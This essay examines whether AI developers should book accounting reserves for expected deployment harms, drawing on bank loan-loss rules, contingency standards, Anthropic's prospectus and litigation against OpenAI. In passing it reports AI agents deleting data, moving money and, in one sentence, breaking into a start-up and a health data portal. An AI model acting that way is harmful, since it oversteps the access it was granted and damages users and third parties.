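# Should AI developers hold reserves against expected harms from deployment?

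## What a reserve is, and how banks moved from incurred to expected losses

A reserve, or provision, is a loss that a company records as an expense before it has paid anyone. Banks keep reserves against loans that borrowers may fail to repay. Accounting rules changed after the 2008 financial crisis, and banks now record these losses much earlier, based on forecasts, instead of waiting for a borrower to get into trouble. AI developers could treat the harm their models are likely to cause in the same way.

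Suppose a developer releases a model to several million people. Based on its tests and earlier models, the company expects some users to act on wrong medical advice and some business customers to lose data when an agent deletes the wrong files. The company will have to pay for part of this harm through lawsuits, settlements and refunds, which its lawyers estimate will eventually cost $50 million. It records revenue from the model starting in the first month. It could record the $50 million as an expense at the same time, or wait until claims arrive, which may take years.

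The $50 million is the developer's own cost, which is smaller than the total harm. If people lose $200 million and the developer has to pay a quarter of it through court judgments, contracts and settlements, a reserve would record only that quarter. The rest of the loss stays with the people who suffered it or with deployers, the businesses that use the model in their own products. The developer must therefore estimate how much harm will occur and then how much of it the company will owe, a second step that a loan estimate doesn't require.

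### Reserve, fund, capital and insurance

To create the reserve, the developer's accountants record a $50 million expense, which lowers the year's profit, and a liability of the same size on the balance sheet, the statement of what the company owns and owes. This puts no money aside for claimants, and the managers can still spend the company's cash on computer chips. When a claimant later wins $5 million, the company pays from whatever cash it then has and lowers the liability by $5 million, with no further effect on profit. A reserve changes when shareholders and lenders learn of a cost, and it may also limit dividends or bonuses that depend on profit.

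Unlike a reserve, a ring-fenced fund puts money aside. It consists of cash or securities that the law separates from the firm's other assets and that can pay only for specified harms. If the developer goes bankrupt, the fund is still available to the people it covers, whereas with only a reserve they would have to claim alongside the other creditors.

Capital is the excess of a firm's assets over its liabilities, and it absorbs losses larger than expected. It need not be cash, and much of a developer's capital may be invested in data centres. A new reserve of $50 million lowers capital by $50 million before tax, because liabilities rise and assets do not. Insurance moves the loss to another company, which collects premiums from many customers and pays claims up to a limit.

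| | Who bears the loss | When the developer bears the cost | Cash set aside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve | The developer's shareholders | When the company records the expense, ahead of payment | No |
| Ring-fenced fund | The developer, through the fund | When it pays money in | Yes, beyond the reach of managers and other creditors |
| Capital | The developer's shareholders | When a loss exceeds the reserve | Not necessarily |
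| Insurance | The insurer, up to the policy limit | Year by year, as premiums | Yes, by the insurer |

A developer can have a reserve, insurance and capital at the same time. If it reserves $50 million but the bill comes to $400 million, and insurance pays $100 million, capital has to absorb the remaining $250 million. If the developer has less capital than that, some claimants go unpaid.

A bank's reserve for bad loans reduces the recorded value of the loans, which are assets, instead of adding a liability. The effect on profit and capital is the same.

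### The incurred-loss rule

Until 2018, most banks outside the United States followed International Accounting Standard 39 (IAS 39), which used an incurred-loss rule: a company could record a loss only after an event had shown that the loss existed. *The Interaction of the IFRS 9 Expected Loss Approach with Supervisory Rules* (Novotny-Farkas, 2016) explains that a bank needed "objective evidence" of a loss on the balance sheet date, and that the standard listed trigger events that could supply it. The bank could not count the effects of later events, even ones it expected. If a loan officer was sure in December that a factory would close in the spring and that many borrowers would then stop paying, the bank still could not record those losses in its December accounts.

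US banks followed a similar rule from their own standard-setter, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). As FASB described the old rule in 2016, banks could not record a credit loss until it was probable or had already occurred.

The incurred-loss rule was strict because it was meant to limit hidden reserves, according to the IASB's *IFRS 9 Financial Instruments* (2014), a summary by the board's staff. A bank that may record losses based only on a forecast can overstate them in a good year and release the excess as profit in a bad year, so investors see smooth earnings and miss the bad year. Requiring evidence of a loss prevents this. But the crisis showed that banks could also do the opposite and delay recording losses they could see coming. According to the staff summary, IAS 39 did not require banks to wait for an actual default, but in practice they often did. Novotny-Farkas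 similarly writes that, on a restrictive reading of the rule, banks recorded a loss only once default was nearly certain.

The rule also made loans look more profitable in their early years. A lender to risky borrowers charges more interest to make up for the defaults it expects. Under IAS 39, the bank counted all of that interest as revenue from the start but recorded nothing for the defaults the extra interest was meant to cover.

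Banks could soften the rule by estimating "incurred but not reported" losses for a whole group of loans. These are losses where, for example, the borrower has already lost a job or a contract but the bank does not yet know. O'Hanlon, Hashim and Li (2018), in *Accounting for credit losses*, report evidence from the American Bankers Association that US banks used this approach substantially more than European banks did. Two banks with equally risky loans could therefore hold rather different reserves under rules that were worded much the same.

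### The reviews after 2008

When defaults rose in the crisis, reserves were low and losses arrived together. Critics called this "too little, too late". The Basel Committee, which writes international banking rules, repeated the phrase in its 2023 letter, *IASB Post-implementation Review of IFRS 9 Financial Instruments Impairment*. The letter welcomed the later reform but noted that it had not yet been tested by significant defaults.

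Governments worried most about procyclicality, the tendency of a rule to make good times better and bad times worse. Low reserves in a boom raise a bank's profit and capital, which lets it lend more. In a slump, the delayed losses reduce its capital and it cuts lending just when borrowers most need credit. The Financial Stability Forum (2009), an international body of financial authorities, asked a working group to find out how much the way banks recorded loan losses contributed to this. It published its recommendations on 2 April 2009, the day of the London summit of the G20, the group of large economies. The G20's *Declaration on Strengthening the Financial System* (2009) took them up, calling on accounting standard-setters to strengthen the recognition of loan losses by the end of that year, using "a broader range of credit information". It treated protection against a downturn as a matter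 for bank supervision, and in a separate passage called for buffers that banks would build in good times and draw down in bad ones.

The fullest argument came in July 2009 from the Financial Crisis Advisory Group (2009), a panel of senior figures from the financial markets that advised both standard-setters. The panel wrote that accounting was "not a root cause" of the crisis, but found that the incurred-loss rule, and the difficulty of picking the right trigger, had in many instances delayed the recognition of losses. Much of the public complaint at the time was the opposite, with bankers saying that market-value accounting had forced them to overstate their losses. The panel answered that banks in most countries still carried a majority of their assets at historic cost, and that the accounts had overstated the value of those assets. It recommended that both standard-setters explore a rule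 based on expected losses, but warned that forecasts give managers room to manage earnings. It added that if bank supervisors want larger reserves than a neutral forecast supports, the extra should appear somewhere that does not affect reported profit.

Both warnings apply to AI developers. An incurred-loss rule would let them leave foreseeable costs out of their accounts, while an expected-loss rule would have them estimate those costs themselves, even though their reported results depend on the estimate.

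The boards missed the G20's deadline by years. They published rival drafts in 2009 and 2010, then tried to agree on a common rule from 2011 until August 2012, when they went back to working separately. The IASB finished its standard, IFRS 9, in July 2014, and FASB finished its own in June 2016.

### IFRS 9: three stages

IFRS 9 has been in force since 1 January 2018. Its expected-loss rule requires a company to record a probability-weighted estimate of future losses before any event has shown that a loss exists. A bank sorts its loans into three stages, which the IASB staff summary describes as follows.

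- Stage 1 begins on the day the bank makes or buys the loan. The bank at once records 12-month expected losses.
- Stage 2 begins when the risk of default has risen significantly since that day. The bank now records lifetime expected losses. A borrower who is more than 30 days late belongs here unless the bank can show otherwise, and 30 days is meant as the latest point.
- Stage 3 covers loans that have defaulted or are about to. The bank still records lifetime losses, and it now counts interest only on the part of the loan that it expects to recover. On a $10,000 loan at 10% with a $4,000 reserve, it counts $600 a year instead of $1,000.

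A loan's 12-month expected losses are the whole loss the bank would take if the borrower defaulted, including any part that would come years later, multiplied by the chance that the borrower defaults within the next 12 months. This is different from the cash the bank expects to miss out on during the coming year. Lifetime expected losses use the chance of default at any time before the loan ends.

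The staff summary gives the example of a bank with home loans across a country, all of which start in Stage 1. When the bank learns that one region's economy has weakened, it moves the loans there to Stage 2, although it cannot yet tell which households will stop paying. Later, when it learns which households have defaulted, it moves only their loans to Stage 3. Under a strict incurred-loss rule, a bank that insisted on evidence about each household would not have recorded a loss until Stage 3.

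The estimate has to be an average over possible outcomes, discounted for the time until the loss occurs. The bank may use any "reasonable and supportable information" that it can get without undue cost or effort. The staff summary says that banks don't need a "crystal ball". They start from past loss rates and adjust them for current conditions and forecasts. IFRS 9 depends on this loss history, and lenders have decades of it.

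The IASB limits the reserve on a healthy loan to 12 months of expected losses because the interest rate already accounts for expected defaults. The borrower pays for them through the interest, so the lender is no poorer on the day it makes the loan. A true loss arises when the risk grows beyond what the interest covers. The board's first draft, in 2009, tried to follow this logic exactly by having banks build up the reserve gradually as the interest came in, but banks found the calculations too hard. The 12-month figure is a rough substitute that the board's members knew was conceptually flawed.

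### CECL: the whole loss on the first day

FASB adopted a simpler rule, the Current Expected Credit Loss model, or CECL. The bank records lifetime expected losses on every loan from the first reporting date, whether or not anything has gone wrong. FASB member R. Harold Schroeder told CFO, a publication for finance executives, "Your reserve gets booked on day one." FASB first set start dates of 2020 and 2021, depending on the kind of company, and later let smaller companies wait until 2023.

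O'Hanlon and colleagues list several objections FASB had to stages. Two ways of measuring the same thing would confuse readers. The reserve would jump when a loan moved from 12-month to lifetime expected losses, and managers could time the move. The point at which a loan moved would also look much like the old trigger that everyone wanted to abolish. For periods beyond its forecasts, CECL lets a bank use its historical loss rates.

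Critics complain that CECL invents a loss. O'Hanlon and colleagues give an example in which a bank lends 1,000 for two years at 10%, so the borrowers owe 100 after one year and 1,100 after two. The bank expects some defaults, so it expects to receive only 1,058.40 in the second year, which gives it an expected return of 8%. Discounted at 8%, the expected payments are worth 1,000, the amount lent. Discounted at the contract rate of 10%, they are worth 965.62, so the bank has to record a loss of 34.38 on the day it makes a fairly priced loan. This counts the expected defaults twice, once in the payments and once in the discount rate. Two FASB members dissented on this ground. They said they knew of no other area of accounting in which a company writes down an asset on the day it buys it at market terms, and they cited commentators' suspicion that the real motive was supervisors' wish for bigger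 reserves.

IFRS 9 is open to the same complaint, since a performing loan carries 12 months of expected losses from the start, but the sums are smaller. Their effect on a bank's equity depends on how many performing loans it has. *Expected-Loss-Based Accounting for the Impairment of Financial Instruments* (O'Hanlon, Hashim and Li, 2015), a study for the European Parliament, found that performing loans at 84 European banks were typically about 90% of all loans and about seven times the banks' equity. At that ratio, every extra 1% of reserve on performing loans reduces equity by about 7%, before tax.

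On the economics the dissenters have the better of it, I think most accountants would grant, for a loan made at a market price.

### A worked example

The basic formula for an expected loss has three parts:

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure

Exposure is the amount the borrower owes at the time of default, and loss given default is the share of it that the bank fails to recover. For a loan that runs several years, the bank calculates the expected loss for each year, discounts it and adds up the results.

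A hypothetical bank makes 1,000 five-year loans of $10,000 each, $10 million in all. Each year 2% of the remaining borrowers default, and the bank loses 40% of what each defaulter owes, or $4,000. To keep the sums simple, nobody repays anything before the end of the five years, and the bank does not discount future losses.

On the first day no borrower has missed a payment. Under a strict incurred-loss rule the reserve is zero. Under IFRS 9 all the loans are in Stage 1, and the reserve is 2% × 40% × $10 million = $80,000. Under CECL the bank needs all five years:

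| Year | Loans still performing at the start | Expected defaults | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20.0 | $80,000 |
| 2 | 980 | 19.6 | $78,400 |
| 3 | 960 | 19.2 | $76,800 |
| 4 | 941 | 18.8 | $75,300 |
| 5 | 922 | 18.4 | $73,800 |
| Total | | about 96 | about $384,000 |

The same loans, with the same prospects, can therefore have a reserve of $0, $80,000 or $384,000. Discounting at 5% a year would reduce the last figure to about $333,000.

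Suppose a large employer closes soon after the loans begin, in a town where 200 of the borrowers live, and their yearly default rate rises to 6%. Under IFRS 9 these 200 loans move to Stage 2. Their reserve rises from $16,000 to about $213,000, and the bank's total from $80,000 to about $277,000. With the higher default rate but no change of stage, their reserve would have risen to only $48,000. Most of the increase therefore comes from the move to Stage 2, which is the cliff that FASB disliked. Under CECL the total starts much higher and rises less, from $384,000 to about $520,000.

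### The US repair for acquired loans

The double count was clearest when one bank bought another's loans. Suppose a bank buys the $10 million portfolio for $9,616,000 because both sides expect $384,000 of losses (leaving interest aside). The price already reflects the expected defaults. Under CECL as FASB first wrote it, the buyer recorded the loans at that price and then took a further $384,000 as an expense, which left them on its books at $9,232,000. Oddly, the buyer did not take this expense on loans whose credit quality had already noticeably deteriorated.

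FASB changed the rule on 12 November 2025. Deloitte's *FASB Amends the Accounting for Purchased Loans* explains that the buyer now adds the expected losses to the purchase price and deducts the reserve from the total. In the example, the buyer pays $9,616,000, records the loans at $10 million with a reserve of $384,000, and has no expense because the net value equals the price paid. The change covers loans acquired with a business. It also covers other loans, but not credit card balances, if the buyer had no part in making them and bought them more than 90 days after they began. Banks must apply the change in financial years that begin after 15 December 2026 and may do so earlier.

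The double-counted reserves were large enough to matter in mergers. *An end to CECL double-counting gives a tailwind to bank M&A* (Stein, 2025) puts them at $6 million to $13 million on a $1 billion portfolio. Stein works for the American Bankers Association, which had lobbied for the change, so the figures come from an interested party. FASB has fixed the double count where a purchase price made it visible but left the general principle unchanged, so a bank that makes its own loans still records the full expense on the first day.

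### Expected losses and unexpected ones

In the example, $80,000 is the average yearly loss, and actual losses will vary around it. If borrowers defaulted independently of each other, the loss would fall between roughly $45,000 and $115,000 in about 19 years out of 20. But borrowers depend on the same economy, so many can default at once. In a recession the default rate might reach 6%, which would bring the year's loss to $240,000. The reserve would cover $80,000 of that, and capital would have to absorb the other $160,000.

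Bank supervisors' rules follow this division, with reserves covering expected losses and capital covering unexpected ones. Under Basel II, the rules that the Basel Committee issued in 2004, a bank that uses its own risk models compares its expected losses, as supervisors define them, with the reserves in its accounts. If the reserves fall short, it deducts the gap from its capital. A bank with expected losses of $80,000 and reserves of $50,000, for example, deducts $30,000 from the capital that counts towards its legal minimum. This reduces what a bank can gain by setting its reserves too low. If the reserves exceed expected losses, the bank may count the surplus as lower-grade capital, up to a limit. The current rules, set out in the Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, still require this comparison.

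Novotny-Farkas points out that bank supervisors prefer high estimates of losses because too small a reserve may cost deposit insurance funds and taxpayers a great deal, while too large a reserve does the supervisor no harm. Accounting standards aim at a neutral figure that investors can use. People harmed by an AI model are more like depositors than investors. A reserve based on a neutral estimate of average losses does little for them in a year when losses are five times the average, and ordinary companies have no capital requirement like the banks' to fall back on. AI losses may also be more correlated than loan defaults, since every copy of a model shares the same flaws. The extreme case is a tail loss, a rare loss so large that it accounts for most of the average.

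### Four layers of AI harm

Harm from AI is less clearly defined than a bank loan, which has a date, an amount and a signature. How much of that harm a reserve could cover depends on the kind of harm. The developer in the earlier example released its model in March. If it draws up its accounts on 31 December, the harm falls into four layers.

| Layer | Example on 31 December | Nearest case at a bank |
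|---|---|---|
| Claims already filed | A customer sued in September over deleted records | A loan in default |
| Harm done but not reported | A user followed bad medical advice in November and has not yet complained | A borrower who has lost a job without the bank's knowledge |
| Harm from future use of a model already released | A user will follow similar advice next June | A healthy loan that may default later |
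| Harm from models not yet released | Next year's model will make mistakes of its own | A loan that the bank has not made |

An incurred-loss rule can cover claims already filed and, with some estimation, harm that has occurred but not been reported. In both cases the damage has already happened, and only the amount owed is uncertain. Separate accounting rules for lawsuits and similar obligations determine how much of these losses a developer records today.

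The move from IAS 39 to IFRS 9 and CECL is relevant mainly to future use of a released model. With both a healthy loan and a released model, the company has already taken the step that creates the risk. But the bank can lose no more than the $10,000 it lent plus interest, while the developer does not know how many people will use the model next year or for what, and no contract caps the damage to outsiders. The developer also has not earned next year's revenue, so recording next year's harm now would put the cost ahead of the income that is supposed to cover it. The dissenters objected to CECL for the same reason, and the objection is stronger here.

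The developer can also withdraw the model, but the accounting for credit cards suggests that it may still have an obligation for next year's harm. The IASB's *Post-implementation Review (PIR) of IFRS 9* (2022), a set of staff slides, explains that IFRS 9 covers promises to lend, some of which previously came under the general rules for provisions. For revolving credit such as cards, the bank may have to estimate losses beyond the contract period, over the time its own risk controls would not in practice protect it. A model that runs on the developer's servers is similar to a card account because the company can cut it off, but perhaps not before the harm occurs. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it cannot recall them.

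The bank rules offer no precedent for reserves against harm from models not yet released. IFRS 9 and CECL do not require a bank to record losses on loans it has neither made nor promised, and a developer can still avoid the harm by changing the model or not releasing it.

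## What AI developers record and insure today

The bank reforms changed how lenders record bad loans but not how companies record possible losses from lawsuits. American companies still account for those under a rule that FASB wrote in 1975, now section 450-20 of its Accounting Standards Codification (ASC 450-20). Companies in Europe and much of the rest of the world use International Accounting Standard 37 (IAS 37), from 1998. Both are incurred-loss rules, so a developer following either one leaves the harm its models will cause next year out of this year's accounts.

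### The American rule

A loss contingency is a possible loss, such as damages in a lawsuit, that depends on future events. Under ASC 450-20, a company records the loss as an expense if it can reasonably estimate the amount and if information available before it issues its accounts indicates that a liability probably already existed on the balance sheet date.

FASB defines "probable" as likely to occur and gives no percentage. Accountants often take it to mean roughly 70% or more. A loss that is less than probable but more than remote is "reasonably possible". The company records nothing for such a loss but describes it in the notes to the accounts. It must also estimate the possible loss, give a range, or state that it cannot make an estimate. Early in a lawsuit, companies often state that they cannot. Companies generally don't need to mention remote losses.

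Suppose a developer's lawyers expect to lose a case and estimate the damages at between $20 million and $100 million. If one figure in the range is a better estimate than the others, the developer records that figure. If none is, it records the low end, $20 million, and discloses that the loss could be up to $80 million higher. Uncertainty about the size of a loss can therefore reduce the amount a developer records.

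A developer can record a loss in a year's accounts only if the harm occurred by the balance sheet date. If an agent deletes a customer's files in November and the customer sues in January, the developer can still record the loss in its December accounts, because the lawsuit is evidence of something that happened before the year ended. If the agent deletes the files in January, the loss belongs to the new year, even if the developer has not yet published the December accounts. At most, the developer mentions a large loss in a note to those accounts.

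FASB also barred reserves for general business risk. Before 1975, some uninsured companies recorded a yearly charge in place of a premium and built up a reserve for fires and injuries that had not happened. FASB ended the practice, reasoning that exposure to a risk is not yet a liability, however predictable the losses may be over many years. The same rule stops an AI developer that cannot buy insurance from building a reserve this way.

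### The international rule

Under IAS 37, a company records a provision when it has a present obligation from a past event, will probably have to pay, and can make a reliable estimate. "Probable" here means more likely than not, a lower threshold than under American accounting rules. The company records its best estimate, which for one lawsuit is often the most likely outcome. For a large group of similar claims, it is the expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If every figure in a range is equally likely, the company records the midpoint.

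The two rules can therefore give different answers for the same developer on the same day:

| Position on 31 December | American rule | International rule |
|---|---|---|
| Loss likely, anywhere from $20 million to $100 million | $20 million | $60 million |
| One lawsuit, 60% chance of losing $100 million | Probably nothing, with a note | About $100 million |
| One lawsuit, 40% chance of losing $100 million | Nothing, with a note | Nothing, with a note |
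| 1,000 similar claims of $100,000, each with a 40% chance of success | About $40 million, if past claims support the 40% | About $40 million |
| A 1% chance of losing $10 billion | Nothing | Nothing |

The last three rows have expected losses of $40 million, $40 million and $100 million. The developer records the second because it comes from many small claims, and leaves out the third because it comes from one unlikely event. Both rules are most likely to leave out tail losses like this one. An expected-loss rule would include all three.

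The IASB is revising IAS 37. It published a draft, *Provisions—Targeted Improvements*, in November 2024, took comments until March 2025, and had issued no final amendments by the end of that year. The draft would reword the test for a past event. A company would meet the new test once it had obtained a benefit or taken an action and, as a result, would or might have to pay something it otherwise would not. The board wrote this mainly because companies now often record levies late.

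A developer could try to argue that releasing a model is the kind of past action that can create a liability under IAS 37. The argument would be strongest for published weights, which a developer cannot take back. But the company must also have no practical ability to avoid paying, and it can usually reduce next year's harm from a model on its own servers by changing or withdrawing the model. In a similar example in IAS 37, a company that will need smoke filters in its factory next year records nothing for them now, because it could change how the factory operates.

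### Where recording stops

The developer with the $50 million estimate released its model in March and closes its accounts on 31 December. Suppose its lawyers divide the $50 million as follows.

| Layer of harm | Expected cost | What the developer may record |
|---|---|---|
| Claims already filed | $5 million | The cases it will probably lose, if it can estimate them |
| Harm done but not reported | $10 million | An estimate, if it has evidence of how many claims will follow |
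| Harm from future use of the released model | $35 million | Nothing |
| Harm from models not yet released | Not part of the $50 million | Nothing |

The accounts therefore include at most $15 million of the $50 million, and a new developer will probably record less. An insurer would use decades of data on late claims to estimate the $10 million of harm incurred but not reported. If a third of claims arrived by December in past years, the insurer multiplies the December total by three. A developer whose product is nine months old has no such ratio, so it may conclude that it cannot make a reasonable estimate. With better data, developers could record this harm under the existing rules.

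More data would not let the developer record the $35 million as a liability. Even if it could predict next year's harm to the dollar, the people who will be harmed are still unhurt on 31 December, so the company owes them nothing on that date.

### Why a loan is different

A bank can record losses it expects next year because the loans are already on its balance sheet. If it shows $10 million of loans but expects not to recover $384,000 of that, it is arguably overstating an asset, and the reserve corrects the figure. The past event is the loan itself, since the bank has already handed over the cash and can do little now except try to collect it.

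The developer has no matching asset whose value needs correcting, and its December accounts don't include next year's revenue from the model. If the developer recorded the $35 million of harm in those accounts without the revenue, next year's profit would look $35 million too high.

Contracts paid in advance are a partial exception. When a business buys a year's access in October, the developer still owes nine months of service in December. Under IAS 37, if the unavoidable cost of delivering that service exceeds what the customer pays, the contract is "onerous" and the developer records the excess at once. Expected harm could make a contract onerous, but only if it were very large, and American rules contain no general requirement of this kind.

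### Product warranties

Warranties look like a counterexample. A company that sells a washing machine with a two-year guarantee records the expected cost of repairs on the day of the sale, when the machine still works. IAS 37 illustrates this with a company that would pay $1 million if all the goods it sold had minor defects and $4 million if all had major ones. (The original is in generic currency units.) From experience, it expects 75% of the goods to have no defects, 20% to have minor ones and 5% to have major ones. The provision is

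(75% × 0) + (20% × $1 million) + (5% × $4 million) = $400,000.

American companies do much the same under a related rule. So accountants let a company record a cost before it appears, provided the company has a large group of similar items and some past experience with them.

A washing machine maker can record expected repair costs because it has already sold the machines and counted the revenue, its promise to repair them is an existing contract, and the cost of a repair has a natural ceiling. Some AI contracts nearly meet these conditions. A developer that promises a refund whenever its coding agent fails a stated test could estimate refunds from the agent's past failure rate and record them as it earns the fees. A promise to restore data that an agent deletes might qualify too.

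The comparison with warranties fails for most of the harm in the four layers. A chatbot subscription renews every month, so a conversation next June belongs to a sale the developer has not yet made. A warranty also protects only the buyer. A stranger whose bank account an agent empties has no contract with the developer and may have a claim in court only once the injury occurs. Manufacturers make the same distinction. They add the cost of replacing a faulty heating element to the warranty reserve at the sale, but treat a fire the element may cause next year as an ordinary loss contingency.

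### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. Securities law requires such a prospectus to list the main risks to investors. These written warnings, called "risk factors", need not include a dollar figure and have no effect on profit.

AI's risks to investors take up about 30% of Anthropic's IPO filing (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). Several of the risks listed concern losses that a reserve or insurance would cover. Anthropic warns that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also warns that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, "may have sufficient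 capacity" to cover the harm from a catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Contracts may not protect the company either. Reuters obtained a draft of the filing a month before the public version. In the draft, Anthropic said that the caps on liability in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" when an agent causes the damage, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, which relays the Reuters report. Its agents can work for days with deep access to a customer's systems, and may delete data or move money in ways that are hard to undo. Anthropic added that courts have not settled whether an agent's act counts as a product, a service or something else. The answer affects how much of the harm the developer must pay for, which is the second step in any estimate of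 a reserve.

Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without an upper limit. Sellers also reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has demanded information from the company, and that the insurance protecting directors and officers from lawsuits is becoming more expensive. US accounting rules generally let a software seller disclose an indemnity against infringement claims without recording a liability when it signs. The seller records the liability later, if a claim against a customer makes payment probable.

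Anthropic records large non-cash estimates in its accounts where a rule requires them. A rise in the estimated value of notes that convert into shares accounted for $72.4 billion of its $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). In the third quarter, it recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Unlike harm from next year's conversations, these figures rest on contracts and promises that already exist.

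*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, enough to pay for any AI lawsuit so far many times over. But according to Rijo, the company has signed purchase commitments and leases of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. If the company failed, people with claims against it would compete with those suppliers for its assets, and an accounting reserve would not give them priority.

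Chakravorti objects to the prospectus's whole approach, which counts harm only when Anthropic might have to pay for it and leaves out the other harm its products could do to people outside the company. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", for those people. He proposes to measure the prospectus against a register of AI harms that he runs, so he is promoting his own project, but his distinction between the company's liabilities and harm to others is sound. A reserve would have the same gap, because it covers only what the developer itself owes.

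SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, filed its own *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in May. Its risk factors take up 38 pages, compared with about 94 in Anthropic's, and also cover rockets and satellites. Accounting rules apply only to material amounts, meaning those large enough to matter to investors. At a company that investors valued at $1.77 trillion in June, a $50 million reserve for harm from a chatbot could be included in "accrued liabilities" without being listed separately. Investors in a smaller developer with no other business would be more likely to see such a reserve.

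### The copyright settlement

The largest AI loss to reach a developer's accounts so far is Anthropic's copyright settlement over pirated books. Three authors sued the company in 2024 for training Claude on pirated copies. In the summer of 2025 a judge found that the training was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. In September 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or around $3,000 a book for roughly 500,000 works (Nolan, 2025). A second judge gave final approval in July 2026. By then, authors and publishers had claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books covered (AP, 2026).

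The case shows that an incurred-loss rule can delay recording a loss until long after the harmful act is over. Anthropic downloaded the books in 2021 and 2022, but nobody sued until 2024, and a loss didn't become hard to deny until the 2025 ruling. Under ASC 450-20, the settlement made the loss probable and fixed its amount, so Anthropic had to record the expense by the third quarter of 2025 at the latest, three or four years after the downloads.

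Under American copyright law, a court can award between $750 and $150,000 for each work, with the top figure reserved for wilful infringement. For the 482,000 books in the Anthropic case, damages could have ranged from about $360 million to $72 billion. If Anthropic had judged before the settlement that it would probably lose, but had found no figure in that range to be a better estimate than any other, the low-end rule would have required a reserve of about $360 million. The settlement was about four times that amount.

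Sellers reports that insurance did not cover the full settlement. The company is paying in instalments. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), a page of investor research, the company paid $450 million on 19 August 2026 and must pay the next instalment by 25 September 2027, or sooner if it raises enough new money.

Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' report on the draft prospectus, cited in *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026). The settlement equals about a third of that year's revenue, but only about eight days of sales at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when revenue reached $17.0 billion. Such growth makes past harm look small in the accounts, but it may also mean that much more harm is on the way, since far more people are using the models.

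The case is a weak precedent for deployment reserves because it concerns how Anthropic obtained its training data, and the company would have owed the money even if it had never released Claude. *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (Ropes & Gray, 2025), a law firm's note, explains that authors gave up claims only for conduct before 25 August 2025, and gave up none over what Claude writes. Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026), states that courts have not authoritatively resolved how copyright law applies to training. Each new claim therefore begins with no liability recorded in the accounts.

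### The suits against OpenAI

The lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT involve harms closer to those a deployment reserve would cover. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and eight other US state attorneys general sued on 14 October. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that the complaints accuse the chatbot of encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. The company says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

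One of the first private suits was filed months after the harm it alleges. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In accounts as of 30 June, the case would have counted as harm done but not reported. By the end of September, it was a filed claim. Whether OpenAI should have recorded anything at either date depends on how likely the company was to lose, and no court had yet decided a case quite like this one.

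Most of these suits are difficult to reserve for, even though the harm is a past event. The law is new, the penalties the states seek depend on how a court counts violations, and a company that denies the claims will seldom call its own defeat probable. A reserve can also help plaintiffs, who may read it as an admission or an opening offer. Companies will therefore probably describe the suits in a note to their financial statements without giving an amount.

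OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron rather than through the usual filings. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, gives revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. If the suits cost OpenAI $1 billion, they would add about 3% to one year's costs. The same suits could matter far more to an individual family, or to a small business that deployed the model.

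Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, told a Reuters event in September 2026 that he does not accept the idea of AI agents that "break loose", and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. He left open what should happen to an innocent user whose tool does something unforeseen. Free Press Journal reported his remarks alongside cases in which OpenAI's agents broke into an AI start-up and an Australian health data portal.

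### What insurers exclude

A developer with no reserve might still be covered if insurers took on the risk, since it would then pay for expected harm each year through its premiums. Ordinary business policies once covered AI because they did not exclude it. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and they are now withdrawing it.

Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes general liability coverage for bodily injury, property damage and claims such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. A narrower one removes coverage only for defamation and similar claims. W. R. Berkley, an insurer, has drafted a much wider exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. The Financial Times reported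 in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. AIG told the newspaper that it had no plans to use its exclusions for the time being.

Insurers worry most about correlated losses. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a single developer's mistake that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. An insurer normally relies on only a few of its customers having large losses in any given year. If thousands of them use the same model, they may all have large losses in the same year.

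### New policies and their limits

A smaller market has developed for businesses that want AI cover. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold guarantees of AI performance since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian start-up that works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, tests a customer's system and covers losses if it later performs worse than expected. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% when the policy began to 85% later, the policy could pay for the damage. Armilla advertises cover of up to $25 million. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, offers up to $50 million for businesses whose AI agents pass an audit against its safety standard.

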